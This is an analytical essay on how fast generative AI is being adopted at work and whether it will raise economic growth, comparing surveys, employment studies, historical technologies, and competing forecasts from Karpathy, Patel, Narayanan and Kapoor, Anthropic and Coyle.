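These are all American figures from between May and October 2026, and any of them could appear in a headline about AI adoption. They are mostly consistent because they measure different things. For example, someone who asked a chatbot to reword three emails last year counts towards the 53% but adds almost nothing to the 6.3%.

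Surveys of AI use can produce different results even when their questions seem the same. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports a two-year study, with Gallup as a partner, which found that 28% of employees used AI at least weekly. In August, 32% told Gallup that they used it a few times a week. The first figure should be the higher one, because anyone who uses AI a few times a week also uses it at least weekly. Differences of a few points between surveys are therefore weak evidence of a trend.

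Use is even more uneven between countries than within the United States. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) compared each country's share of Claude use with its share of the working-age population. The ratio was 4.6 for Singapore and 0.27 for India. Claude is only one product, so the ratios for AI as a whole may differ, but richer countries are very likely ahead there too.

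### How much of the work AI does

The St. Louis Fed's researchers call adoption "widespread but shallow". They asked nearly 14,000 workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they performed, and which of those tasks they regularly did with AI's help. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI. But fewer than 3% of tasks were done with AI by more than half of the workers who performed them.

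Most of the occupations with the highest AI use were in computing, led by computer research scientists at 87%. Only 5% of animal caretakers used AI. Some results differed sharply from predictions based on what AI can do. Researchers had expected 61% of medical secretaries to use it, but only 17% did, probably because they handle private records and mistakes can have serious consequences. Among laundry and dry-cleaning workers, 49% used AI, about twice as many as predicted.

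People in the same occupation also differed widely in how they used AI, and age, education and sex explained little of this. Workers who had used AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks. If experience is the cause, people will use AI for more of their tasks as they gain experience, even if the models stop improving. But people who find AI useful are more likely to keep using it for six months, so experience may explain less than it seems to.

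Nordqvist reports that in May 2026, workers' estimates of the time generative AI saved them came to 2.2% of all working hours, or 53 minutes per worker in a 40-hour week, including workers who do not use AI. Bick, Blandin and Deming ask users how many extra hours they would have needed last week to do the same work without AI (*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*). The highest possible answer is "more than 4", so the survey cannot distinguish a saving of five hours from one of fifteen.

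That may matter, because Lazer and colleagues found that the savings are concentrated among a few workers. A third of workers said AI saved them at least an hour a week. Only 9% said it saved them eight hours or more, but they accounted for over half of all the hours saved. If everyone in these groups saved only the minimum for their group, the average across all workers would be 58 minutes a week. The two surveys therefore roughly agree on the total, but few workers save close to the average, because most save nothing and a few save a full day.

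These are workers' own estimates of how long a task would have taken without AI, and such estimates are hard to make even with no reason to exaggerate. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most notice no change in how much they collaborate or in their mental effort.

### Profits and productivity

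At most companies, the time saved with AI does not show up in the accounts. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the consulting firm McKinsey reported that only 37% of companies in its survey saw any effect of AI on operating profit, however small, and that this share had not risen.

Employees are more positive. In Gallup's May 2026 survey, 65% of those whose organisation had introduced AI said it had improved their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. Gallup concludes that AI mostly speeds up existing ways of working. That may be right, but the comparison exaggerates the contrast, because the 65% includes people who noticed a slight improvement, while the 14% leaves out people who agreed less strongly. Only 17% called the effect on their productivity "extremely positive", close to the 14%.

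National figures are harder to interpret. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, reports that US output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.8% in the last quarter of 2025. But output per hour also rises when demand is strong. For example, a restaurant with more customers serves more meals with the same waiters. Output per hour rose only 0.2% over the year on a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure that removes this effect.

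The adjustment explains only part of the gap between 1.8% and 0.2%, because the first figure is one quarter's growth expressed as a yearly rate, while the second covers a whole year. Both are reasonable evidence that AI had not transformed the American economy by the end of 2025. But they predate most of the rise in the freelance scores, so they are little help in predicting what the models of late 2026 will do.

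If time savings had grown evenly since ChatGPT's release to reach 2.2% of working hours in May 2026, and people had used all the saved time to produce more, AI would have added about 0.6 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour. Even that would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in three or four years of data. The real contribution was probably smaller, because some people will have used the time for longer breaks, or finished work early that then waited for someone else to deal with it.

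Frey emphasises the "verification tax", the time people spend checking AI's work. AI needs checking in a way a spreadsheet does not, because it can invent a source that looks real. In April 2026 lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York firm, had to answer for fabricated citations that opposing lawyers had found in a court filing. If AI saves an hour of drafting but a senior lawyer spends 50 minutes checking the draft, the firm gains only ten minutes, and may lose money because the senior lawyer's time costs more.

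Companies may also have to reorganise before AI is much use to them. Appel and colleagues found that complex tasks require a lot of background information, which many firms keep in scattered files or in employees' heads. Collecting it costs money now and brings benefits later, as in the productivity J-curve.

The best sign of an effect on productivity comes from comparing industries. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found that productivity grew faster in recent years in industries that used more AI, and that the relationship was about as strong in Europe as in the United States. They do not claim that AI caused the faster growth. Fast-growing industries such as software may simply adopt new tools sooner.

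### Jobs: young workers and whole industries

Esposito and Zhang review several employment studies that seem to conflict. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked AI use to administrative records and found no effect on workers' earnings or hours. They could rule out effects larger than 2% two years after adoption. In the United States, Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen 16% in the occupations most exposed to AI (those where it could help with the most tasks), relative to less exposed ones. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs applied a similar method to later data and put the gap at 20% for the youngest workers by August 2026, and 7% for workers of all ages.

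Both results can be true, because a company that needs fewer people may keep its current staff and stop hiring beginners. Established workers' pay and hours would then hardly change, while new graduates would struggle to find jobs. Denmark and the United States also differ in many ways. The American finding has other possible explanations, such as technology firms cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic.

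Companies blamed AI for more than 100,000 job cuts in the first half of 2026, according to a count by the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas cited in the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. American employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month, so this is around 1% of layoffs over those six months. Some of these companies may have blamed AI to avoid admitting to weak sales, while other companies may have replaced people with AI without announcing it.

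Esposito and Zhang compared 72 American industries from the end of 2022 to the first quarter of 2026 to see whether those more exposed to language models had lost more jobs at existing workplaces or gained more at new ones. They found no clear pattern in either. At existing workplaces, each additional standard deviation of exposure was associated with a 1.1% loss of employment, but the standard error was 1.9 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 5% to a gain of nearly 3%.

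To interpret this, they built a model in which AI both saves labour in existing products and makes it easier to develop new ones. They assumed that AI makes computing 50% more efficient. If the whole improvement arrives at once and companies need time to expand, paid working hours fall 4.6% immediately. If it spreads over about seven years, which is closer to AI's actual path, hours never fall more than 0.23% below their starting level and recover in about the seventh year, when new products have created enough work to replace what AI removed.

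Esposito and Zhang rule out a sudden loss of 4.6% because it would have been obvious in national payrolls. A loss of 0.23%, or one working hour in about 430, is far too small to detect in data this noisy. They say plainly that their result is what the model predicts for a slow effect, but also what they would have found if AI had no effect on employment. Because the size of the improvement is an assumption, the model shows that the figures could contain an undetected slow effect, but it cannot show that they do.

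The two possibilities should eventually look different, and Esposito and Zhang expect the difference to appear first in the hiring of beginners in exposed occupations. The studies of young workers fit that prediction, and they are also consistent with the lack of a pattern across industries. If workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations make up 2% of an industry's workforce, a 16% fall in their number reduces the industry's employment by only about 0.3%. The loss of hand spinning was similarly hard to see in national totals.

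New firms may be another early sign. Esposito and Zhang cite two studies that found 10% to 20% more start-ups in the industries where AI helps founders most. In the computer era, between 1982 and 1998, American firms in their first year added an average of 2.8 million jobs a year, while older firms together lost about a million. But most AI-era start-ups are still too small or too new to show up in payroll figures. When statistics record job losses sooner than new jobs, any technology looks worse for workers at first than it turns out to be.

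### Software, call centres and mathematics

Frey argues that AI helps most where people can easily check its work. This fits the fields that have changed fastest. Programmers can run tests on code, customer-service calls follow standard patterns, and a computer can verify a formal proof.

The St. Louis Fed reports that around 80% of computer programmers use AI for their jobs. Gallup found that 44% of employees in the technology industry use it every day, compared with 16% of all employees. Appel and colleagues found that the share of Claude conversations about writing new code doubled in the eight months to August 2025, from 4.1% to 8.6%, while the share about fixing errors fell.

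In a randomised trial in early 2025, experienced programmers working on their own projects took 19% longer when they could use AI, mainly because they spent time writing instructions and correcting the results. Frey cites the trial as evidence of the verification tax. It deserves some weight because it was randomised, but the tools have changed a great deal since then. In November 2026 Anthropic described Fable 5.2 as able to work for days on loosely defined engineering problems. The model scored 49.1% on one programming test, compared with 32.4% for the previous version.

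Esposito and Zhang report that employment in American computer services has fallen since late 2022. The end of the pandemic hiring boom explains the first part of the fall better than AI does, because the decline began around the time ChatGPT came out, when AI could do little programming without help. AI may explain more of the later part, just as power looms explain the later decline in weavers' pay better than the earlier one.

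Call centre employment grew for more than a decade before it began to fall. Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that worldwide employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The fall began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the call centre workers who changed jobs stayed in customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay.

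A large field study that Frey cites found that an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support workers by about 14%, with the largest gains for beginners. If every call centre achieved this and the number of calls stayed the same, employers would need 12% fewer workers. So far employment has fallen by less than half that much, and companies were moving customers to websites and apps long before chatbots improved. The Philippine industry still added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to its own association. At the recent rate of decline, about 2% a year, worldwide call-centre employment would take some 35 years to halve, which is most of a working life, although the decline could easily speed up.

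In mathematics, early-career researchers have begun to doubt their prospects before any large loss of jobs. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026), by Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff of MIT, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Nearly all respondents answered before OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on 6 October, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came after that release.

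People worried about AI may have been more likely to respond, and their answers describe how they feel about their prospects, not actual job losses. Universities also employ mathematicians to teach, and a machine that writes proofs does not replace that work. But expectations alone can change a profession, because a student who leaves for another career this year will not be available in ten years if the fear turns out to be mistaken. The same risk arose when Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists.

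### AI and earlier technologies at the same age

Esposito and Zhang compare AI with three earlier technologies by counting from the first usable product of each.

| Technology | Year of first usable product | Use at work, with years since that product |
|---|---|---|
| Electric motors (share of factory power) | 1896 | 10% after 8 years |
| Personal computer (share of workers) | 1977 | 25% after 7, 37% after 12, 46% after 16 |
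| Internet (share of workers) | 1995 | 26% after 5, 42% after 6, still 42% after 8 |
| Generative AI (share of workers) | 2019 | 33% after 5, 45% after 7 |

AI's lead over the personal computer also holds if we start counting from the products that made each technology a mass standard, the IBM PC in 1981 and ChatGPT in 2022. By that count, computers had reached 25% of workers after three years, and AI had reached 45% after three and a half.

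The comparison with the internet depends on the starting dates chosen. One way to avoid this is to compare how quickly each technology grew from a similar level. The share of workers using AI rose from 33% to 45% in a little under two years. The internet went from 26% to 42% between 2000 and 2001, while computers took four years to go from 37% to 46%. By this measure, AI is spreading faster than the computer did but more slowly than the internet at its fastest. Internet use then stayed at 42% for two years, so AI's recent pace of growth may not continue.

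AI's quick start also owes a lot to earlier technologies that spread more slowly. Appel and colleagues point out that it runs on equipment people already have and that anyone who can type can use it. A factory owner in 1900 had to buy motors and wiring before getting any benefit from electricity, and an office in 1980 had to buy computers, but an employee in 2023 only had to open a web page. This makes it quicker to start using AI, but helps much less with the later work of reorganising a company around it, which took so long with electricity.

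On the first two dates, invention and a usable product, AI has been about as fast as the personal computer and much faster than electricity. Whether it has reached the third date, when most people use it, depends on the definition. Most working-age Americans now use generative AI for something, and in February 2026 half of employees told Gallup that they used AI at work at least a few times a year. AI reached that level of use much sooner than the computer did. But three quarters of American businesses were not yet using AI in October 2026, and more than nine tenths of working hours did not involve generative AI in May.

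AI is not measurably ahead of earlier technologies on the fourth date, an effect on national output, but it isn't late either. AlexNet is 14 years old, the age the microprocessor reached in 1985, two years before Solow's remark and about a decade before computers had their strongest effect on American productivity.

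## The dispute over whether AI will keep to the historical pace

In October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and his interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, drew opposite lessons from the same economic history. Karpathy said he had looked for the effect of AI in the figures for gross domestic product (GDP) and could not find it. Nor could he find the effect of computers or mobile phones, which he thought had brought about a great deal of change. He concluded that people take up even the most important technologies so slowly that the effects average out into one smooth curve. He expects the same of AI, with growth staying at about 2% a year.

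Patel thinks growth could reach 20%. In his view, AI that could fully replace a person at a computer would differ from earlier inventions because it would be labour itself, as if the world had gained billions of workers. Karpathy objected that this assumed a sudden jump with no historical precedent. Patel replied that the Industrial Revolution had raised growth tenfold, from about 0.2% to 2% a year, even though someone who looked closely at 1770 or 1870 would have found no single key invention.

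### What the record says about both

Karpathy is right that American growth has kept to the same trend for about 150 years. But computers are easier to find in the statistics than he suggests. They account for most of the speed-up in productivity growth after 1995, though they did not raise growth permanently.

Both men also spoke at times as if growth had been 2% a year for two or three centuries. By Halperin's figures, it was about 0.1% a year around 1750 and 1% around 1870, and reached 2% only later. Patel's tenfold increase is therefore realistic, and it is good evidence that growth can change a lot. But the increase took more than a century, so it is poor evidence that growth can change quickly.

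If growth rose from 2% to 20% over 150 years, by the same proportion each year, it would be 2.3% after ten years, 2.7% after twenty and 4.3% after fifty. So Karpathy would seem right for the first couple of decades, even if Patel turned out to be right.

Growth rates can also be a poor guide to how much life is changing. In September 2022 an AI researcher predicted that American growth would rise above 20% within ten years. Marginal Revolution's *The forthcoming rate of economic growth?* (2022) answered that electricity, consumer goods and fast travel had produced an entirely different world in the fifty years after 1870 without extreme growth rates. Rinehart's *The Industrial Revolution Was Slower Than You Think* (2026) similarly compares the British economy's growth of 2.3% a year in its strongest years, when Dickens and Marx were writing in London, with the American average of 2.2% from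 2000 to 2025.

### How steady automation could speed up growth

Karpathy's objection about a sudden jump is weaker than it seems, because growth can accelerate even if technology advances at a constant pace. This could happen in an economy that needs 100 kinds of task in fixed proportions. Each year machines take over one more task at negligible cost, and the people who did it move to the remaining tasks.

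| Tasks people still do | Output per worker, compared with the start | Growth from automating the next task |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1% |
| 50 | 2 times | 2% |
| 10 | 10 times | 11% |
| 5 | 20 times | 25% |

Growth takes fifty years to rise from 1% to 2%, and another forty to reach 11%. If machines instead took over 2% of the remaining tasks each year, growth would stay at about 2% indefinitely. This second case is close to Karpathy's account, in which people have gradually automated work for hundreds of years. People also keep inventing new tasks, which delays reaching the bottom of the table.

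Whether AI keeps to the historical pace depends on how much work it eventually leaves for people. Karpathy guesses that only 10% to 20% of the economy is work that someone could do from home on a computer. Lambert puts knowledge work at roughly half of the US economy. If AI did all of this work and nothing else, output per worker would rise by 11% to 25% on Karpathy's guess, which over twenty years would add 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points to annual growth. On Lambert's figure, output per worker would double, which would add 3.5 points a year over the same period. In both cases the extra growth would then stop, unless robots took over physical work too or AI sped up invention.

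A model from Epoch AI gives much larger effects. According to *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth may exceed 20% a year when AI does only 30% of economically useful tasks, although growth above 30% requires AI to do 50% to 70% of them. In the fixed-proportions example, automating 30% of tasks raises output by 43% once. Unlike that example, Epoch AI's model lets an economy with plenty of cheap AI work manage with somewhat less of everything else. One parameter sets how much less, and the more that slow tasks hold back fast ones, the later growth takes off. There is little evidence about this parameter's value in an economy with very capable AI, so growth above 20% with 30% of tasks automated is a possibility that depends on the value chosen.

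### The case for the historical pace

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades because new methods, new products and their adoption each take time. They treat tasks where mistakes have serious consequences separately. They describe this gradual change as the median outcome, without giving probabilities, and do not try to predict what comes afterwards. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, they say, it would have been useful to think about what an industrial world might look like, but futile to try to predict electricity or computers.

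Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* in November 2026, after a year of rapid progress in AI. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think the speed at which people and organisations change will set the pace.

Their main example is medicine. People who expect AI to cure most diseases within a few years tend to overlook clinical trials, which are slow because of regulation and the need to protect patients. Suppose a new drug takes twelve years, with four for discovery and eight for trials and approval. If AI made discovery instant, the drug would still take eight years.

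Kapoor and colleagues think many sceptics stop there and should go on to ask whether trials could be faster, for instance by replacing some testing with computer simulation. Allowing for faster trials makes their position more plausible but also less certain, because a bottleneck that people can remove may not last for decades. In 2020 companies developed and tested COVID-19 vaccines in under a year, partly by running stages of the trials at the same time. But governments had paid for much of the work in advance, and few drugs get that much money and attention.

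Lambert gives a more political reason for slow change. He describes the present as the first five years of a fifty-year diffusion. Earlier industrial revolutions gave ordinary people goods they could see and use, such as cheap clothes and cookware in the first and sewing machines, bicycles and indoor plumbing in the second. Many of AI's benefits will be indirect. A patient who recovers thanks to a drug AI helped discover will probably thank the doctor. Meanwhile, people see data centres going up and technology companies getting richer, and Lambert worries that a backlash could stall AI as one stalled nuclear power in the United States.

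This comparison makes the past look slightly better than it was. During Engels' pause, many British workers also waited decades before they could buy much more. Lambert mentions this period himself and says that if AI's leaders expect something similar, people who do not benefit are right to resist.

Even some people who sell AI have become more cautious about how fast it will be adopted. Wright (2026), in *Sam Altman Admits It’s Going to Take a Long Time*, quotes OpenAI's head as saying that changing people's behaviour "is much harder than the tech nerds realize". Altman has a commercial interest in predicting fast adoption, so his caution deserves some weight.

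Frey thinks AI may not even match the computer, which raised growth in American output per hour to about 3% a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s. His main reason is the verification tax, since people have to check AI's drafts, whereas they could trust a spreadsheet's arithmetic. Mistakes also do more damage when an AI agent can move money or delete a database. Frey adds that firms may hire fewer beginners because AI can do their work, and later have too few experts to check AI's output.

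Frey's argument depends on how often AI is wrong. If one draft in five contains a serious error, someone has to read every draft. If the rate falls to one in 10,000, many firms could check a sample, as factories do with screws. Frey recommends better records of where each claim came from, which would also make checking cheaper. But courts, insurers and regulators would have to accept these methods, and he doubts that these institutions can change as quickly as AI companies release models.

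### The case for a faster pace

The simplest reason to expect faster change is that software is easy to copy. An AI company can give all its customers a better model on the same day. Firms that have already reorganised around AI may therefore benefit from each improvement without repeating the whole reorganisation.

The improvements are also frequent. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, told an audience at Harvard in September 2026 that the range of tasks models can complete on their own doubles every four to seven months, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic's chief economist looks ahead to the "AI future"* (Zhao, 2026). Copying has limits, however, because the models run on chips in data centres that companies have to build and supply with power.

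AI may also be able to do some of the work needed to adopt it. Patel compares it to an experienced, intelligent immigrant, who can find a job or start a company without anyone planning how they will fit into the economy. An AI agent can write the software that connects it to a company's records, whereas people had to redesign factories around the electric motor.

The comparison also suggests where adoption could stall. An immigrant doctor may have to wait years for a licence. McCrory said that large companies keep data behind internal barriers and have to reorganise it before AI has much effect. An AI agent could do much of the reorganising, but a manager still has to decide what it may see and who will answer for its mistakes. AI will probably help most with its own adoption in new companies, which have few old systems and can give an agent wide access from the start.

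The most consequential argument is that AI can speed up AI research. I. J. Good described this feedback loop in 1965, and researchers now call it recursive self-improvement (RSI). It could improve AI so much that past rates of adoption would be no guide to future ones. Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, says that OpenAI and Anthropic already run thousands of AI agents at once to improve their own work. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told economists and bankers to expect rapid change in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in October 2026. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, calls it evident that "we're in the early stages of the singularity", a term for progress too fast for people to follow.

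Kapoor and colleagues have tried to test this directly. They think AI does much worse on long, open-ended work than on the easily verified tasks that most evaluations use. They asked AI agents to carry out open-ended AI research and gave the resulting papers to expert reviewers, who clearly rejected them. This is evidence against the idea that AI can already replace AI researchers. But AI can speed up research without replacing anyone, and the mathematical proofs of 2026 show that it can do original work of the highest quality where a computer can check the answer.

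Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, takes a middle position. He expects models to surpass people within a few years at the engineering needed to train AI across many chips. Researchers could then run many more experiments, but he does not think this would make the models very different in nature. If he is right, a shortage of good ideas will limit progress more than programming does, and AI will improve quickly but not explosively.

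Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, accepts that a break such as recursive self-improvement could make the normal-technology view fail. He also argues that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. These claims are compatible, since even an extremely capable system would have to be deployed in hospitals, courts and building sites before it could replace the people there.

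### Replacing labour as coal replaced land

*Explosive growth from substitution* argues that British growth accelerated largely because the economy came to depend less on land, and that AI could raise growth more than computers did by making the economy depend less on labour.

Land held growth back because its supply was fixed. Bouscasse and colleagues' preferred estimates imply that land's importance to English output had roughly halved by 1860. If the number of workers and the amount of equipment both grow 1.5% a year on the same area of land, then without better methods, output per head falls by about 0.8% a year if land matters as much as it did before the Industrial Revolution, and by 0.4% if it matters as much as in 1860. Better methods have to make up this loss before people become richer, so when the loss is halved, more of each improvement goes toward raising incomes.

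Labour limits growth today in a similar way, because a country can use its savings to build more machines but not to create more adults. In the standard model of economic growth, once equipment is growing in line with output, output per head grows at the rate

*g*<sub>A</sub> / *s*<sub>L</sub>

where *g*<sub>A</sub> is growth in total factor productivity and *s*<sub>L</sub> is labour's share of national income. Higher output pays for more equipment, which raises output again, and the effect is stronger when less of production depends on people. The table keeps productivity growth at 1.2% a year and changes only labour's share.

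| Labour's share of income | Long-run growth in output per head |
|---|---|
| 60% | 2% |
| 45% | 2.7% |
| 30% | 4% |
| 6% | 20% |

If labour's share fell to zero, growth would depend mainly on how quickly machines could build more machines. But labour's share would have to fall very far before growth became explosive. Growth would also take time to accelerate, because companies would first have to build the power stations and factories. *Explosive growth from substitution* makes the same point against the idea that software alone could cause explosive growth.

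The post's account fits the later part of the Industrial Revolution better than the beginning. It says that steam freed Britain from its dependence on land around 1800, but steam engines did little for the economy until the 1830s, and coal had been replacing wood for heat long before that. Even after the change, British growth was only about 1% a year, so the precedent supports a lasting acceleration more than an explosive one.

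According to the post, the two things to measure today are how large a part of the economy AI services become and how much labour goes into providing them, including designing chips, building data centres and generating electricity. If AI services made up most of the economy but still needed many engineers and electricians, the supply of those workers would limit growth. The post's author knows of no serious estimate of this labour share. In the economy as a whole, labour's share of income has not fallen much in the 2020s.

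### Growth modes and the oldest data

Some people expect faster growth because of a much longer pattern. In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson fitted estimates of world output over two million years with three modes of steady growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry. Growth in each mode was roughly a hundred times faster than in the one before. He thought this weakly suggested that a new mode could begin within a century, in which the world economy would double in days.

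Others see a continuous acceleration instead of separate modes. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) plots the size of the world economy against the time it took to double and finds the Industrial Revolution almost exactly on the trend, though it calls this analysis very crude. A trend of this kind, if extended, reaches infinite output some time this century, which is impossible, so it has to break at some point. It may already have broken, since world growth in recent decades has been slower and steadier than the trend implied.

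Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* questions both patterns because the early data are poor. Estimates of world output before about 1500 rest largely on guesses about population. Garfinkel also finds that the model of continuous acceleration probably exaggerates how much innovation drove growth before modern times. He concludes that there is less reason to expect a growth explosion than people might suppose. He finds it plausible that the Industrial Revolution was a change from one phase to another, which is closer to Hanson's view. But two such changes, farming and industry, are very little evidence about when a third might come.

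Uncertain data matter especially for claims about ratios. A rise in growth to 1% a year is a tenfold increase if the earlier rate was 0.1%, but a 33-fold increase if it was 0.03%, and historians cannot reliably tell these early rates apart. The increase in percentage points is almost the same either way, at 0.9 or 0.97.

Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* replies that even if better data ruled out a long acceleration, a new forecast would probably still give a good chance of explosive growth this century. The best support for this is a mechanism that does not depend on ancient statistics. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, describes a loop in which more ideas supported more people, who had more ideas. The loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children, which would explain why growth stopped accelerating. AI could restart it if new ideas led to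 more AI systems and those systems produced more ideas. This would require AI to be good at research in many fields, including those where nobody can quickly check the answer.

### Clancy's 2.8%

Clancy accepts that British growth rose about fifteenfold, but finds a tenfold rise today harder to believe. People who defend forecasts of 20% growth often say that someone in the 1700s would have found modern growth just as incredible. Clancy replies that ten times the medieval average was only 0.7%, and growth varied so much from year to year that years that good were fairly common. Years with ten times average growth are far rarer for the world economy today.

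Clancy therefore compares the acceleration during the Industrial Revolution, when growth rose by 0.95 percentage points, with the normal variation in growth between years. If annual growth varied as much now as it did then, an equivalent rise would take it from 2% to about 3%. Using the actual variation, he finds that growth in the richest economies would rise to around 2.8% a year.

This is a good answer to the argument about what people would have found incredible, but it is less useful for judging what is possible. English growth varied mainly because of harvests, disease and war, and the size of those swings did not determine how fast technology could eventually improve. If AI replaced most labour, Clancy's calculation gives no reason to expect growth to stay near 2.8%.

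Still, growth of 2.8% would be a turning point, although few people would notice it in any one year. After fifty years, incomes would be 48% higher than with growth of 2%, and after a century they would be more than twice as high.

### Anthropic's scenarios and Coyle's reply

In September 2026 Anthropic published three scenarios for the American economy, with annual growth of 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4%. NPR's *A new Anthropic model* (2026) says the differences depend on how capable AI is, how quickly people adopt it, whether it helps workers or replaces them, and whether people who lose their jobs find new ones. Brown's *How AI might reshape the economy* (2026) gives the size of the economy in each scenario, starting from about $31 trillion in January 2026. The last two columns are calculated from those figures.

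| Scenario | Growth rate given | Output in January 2030 | Compared with no AI | Average growth, 2026–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | – | $33.6 trillion | – | 2.0% |
| Modest | 2.4% | $34.1 trillion | 1.6% higher | 2.4% |
| Substantial | 5.4% | $36.3 trillion | 8% higher | 4.1% |
| Extreme | 15.4% | $44.4 trillion | 32% higher | 9.4% |

In the two faster scenarios, average growth is well below the given rates of 5.4% and 15.4%. Growth must therefore speed up along the way, and those are probably the rates near the end. This makes it easier to misread the extreme scenario as 15% growth every year.

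Clancy's 2.8% falls between the modest and substantial scenarios. He measures income per head, while Anthropic measures total output, which also rises with population. On Anthropic's measure, his figure would be a little over 3%.

NPR reports that in the extreme scenario nearly 14% of workers lose their jobs to AI and fewer than half of those find new ones. According to Zhao, labour's share of income falls from 60% to about 45%. In the formula above, that fall raises long-run growth only from 2% to 2.7%, so the extreme scenario must also assume that AI raises productivity much faster.

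McCrory also estimated that if the time people already save by using Anthropic's models spread across the economy over ten years, growth in output per hour would rise by 1.8 percentage points. People choose to give AI the tasks it does well, so it may save less time on others. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, said at the same event that the parts of the economy nobody can yet automate could hold back overall growth. Anthropic also sells the technology, although it published a scenario in which AI changes little, which suggests that it takes that possibility seriously.

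In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), the economist Diane Coyle criticises Anthropic's scenarios, and most economic studies of AI, for estimating how much more people could produce without considering what they would want the extra output for. Output has economic value, she argues, only if it meets somebody's needs. She compares AI with electric light. Between the mid-nineteenth and late twentieth centuries, the work needed to pay for an hour of good reading light fell from three hours to less than half a second. People used much more light, but they did not spend most of their income on it. Electricity generation is now about 2% of British GDP and printing about 0.5%, although the modern economy could not exist without either.

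Coyle's argument implies that AI services could add less to growth as they become cheaper, because a sector's contribution is roughly its share of the economy multiplied by its productivity growth. If AI services were 20% of the economy and their productivity rose 50% a year, they would add ten percentage points to growth. If they became so cheap that their share fell to 2%, the same productivity growth would add one point. She expects spending to move towards things AI cannot make cheap, such as trust, personal relationships and handmade goods.

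This conflicts with *Explosive growth from substitution*, in which AI services have to become a large majority of the economy. The history of light, food and printing supports Coyle, since people spent a smaller share of their income on each as it became cheap. But none of those technologies could do most other kinds of work. When light became cheap, people spent the savings on things that other people had to make. If AI and robots could make those things too, there might be little left to spend the savings on except what people want specifically from other people. That could still be a large part of the economy, particularly in care, teaching and entertainment.

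### What both sides agreed in 2025

The best-known forecast opposed to the normal-technology view is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people within about three years. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, September 2025) includes a section on why it was hard to find a middle ground between the two views.

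Two months later, they and the *AI 2027* team listed their points of agreement in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until there was "strong AGI", meaning AI at least as capable as people in every area. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it soon, but that it might not exist this decade. Both sides expected AI to be at least as important as the internet. They thought models would soon get top marks on most existing tests but might still fail at ordinary tasks that people find easy.

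The two sides agree on enough that their dispute is narrower than it often sounds. They disagree mainly about whether AI will soon be able to do almost everything people can, and how much human institutions would slow it down if it could. Neither side thinks today's adoption figures settle the dispute, because both expected AI to spread in a fairly ordinary way at this stage. High scores in mathematics and programming do not settle it either.

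### Observations that would separate the two views

| What to observe | If AI keeps to the historical pace | If change is much faster |
|---|---|---|
| Labour needed to provide AI services, including chips and power | Remains a large part of the cost | Falls steadily |
| AI services as a share of the economy | Rises, then levels off or falls as they get cheaper | Rises towards a majority |
| Open-ended research by AI agents | Reviewers reject most of it, or people have to guide it closely | Reviewers accept it, and better models follow more quickly |
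| Established companies | Take many years to reorganise | Reorganise within a year or two, with AI doing most of the work |
| Growth in output per hour | Stays within its past range | Stays above 5% a year for several years |

The labour needed to provide AI services may be the most useful of these to track, because researchers could start measuring it now. They could study chip-making, construction and power generation separately and then combine the results.

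AI's share of the economy will not show which view is right for some years, because both predict that it will rise at first. How spending responds to a fall in price would help to distinguish them. If AI services became much cheaper and total spending on them levelled off, that would support Coyle. If spending kept rising rapidly despite the lower price, that would suggest AI was taking over more and more kinds of work.

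If reviewers began to accept papers that AI agents had written without help, AI would be able to do more of a researcher's job than it can today. To show that this was speeding up progress, researchers would also have to find that the time between comparable improvements in AI had shortened, after accounting for companies' increased spending on chips.

GDP data could reveal a large acceleration quickly but not a small one. If annual growth varies with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, a rise from 2% to 5.4% would be detectable within about two years. This assumes no unusual events like the recovery from the pandemic, which raised American growth to about 6% in 2021. A rise to Clancy's 2.8% would take 5 to 25 years to detect, depending on how much of the output lost in recessions later returned. National accounts could therefore rule out Anthropic's extreme scenario by 2030, but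 probably could not show by then whether AI had started a change as large as the Industrial Revolution.
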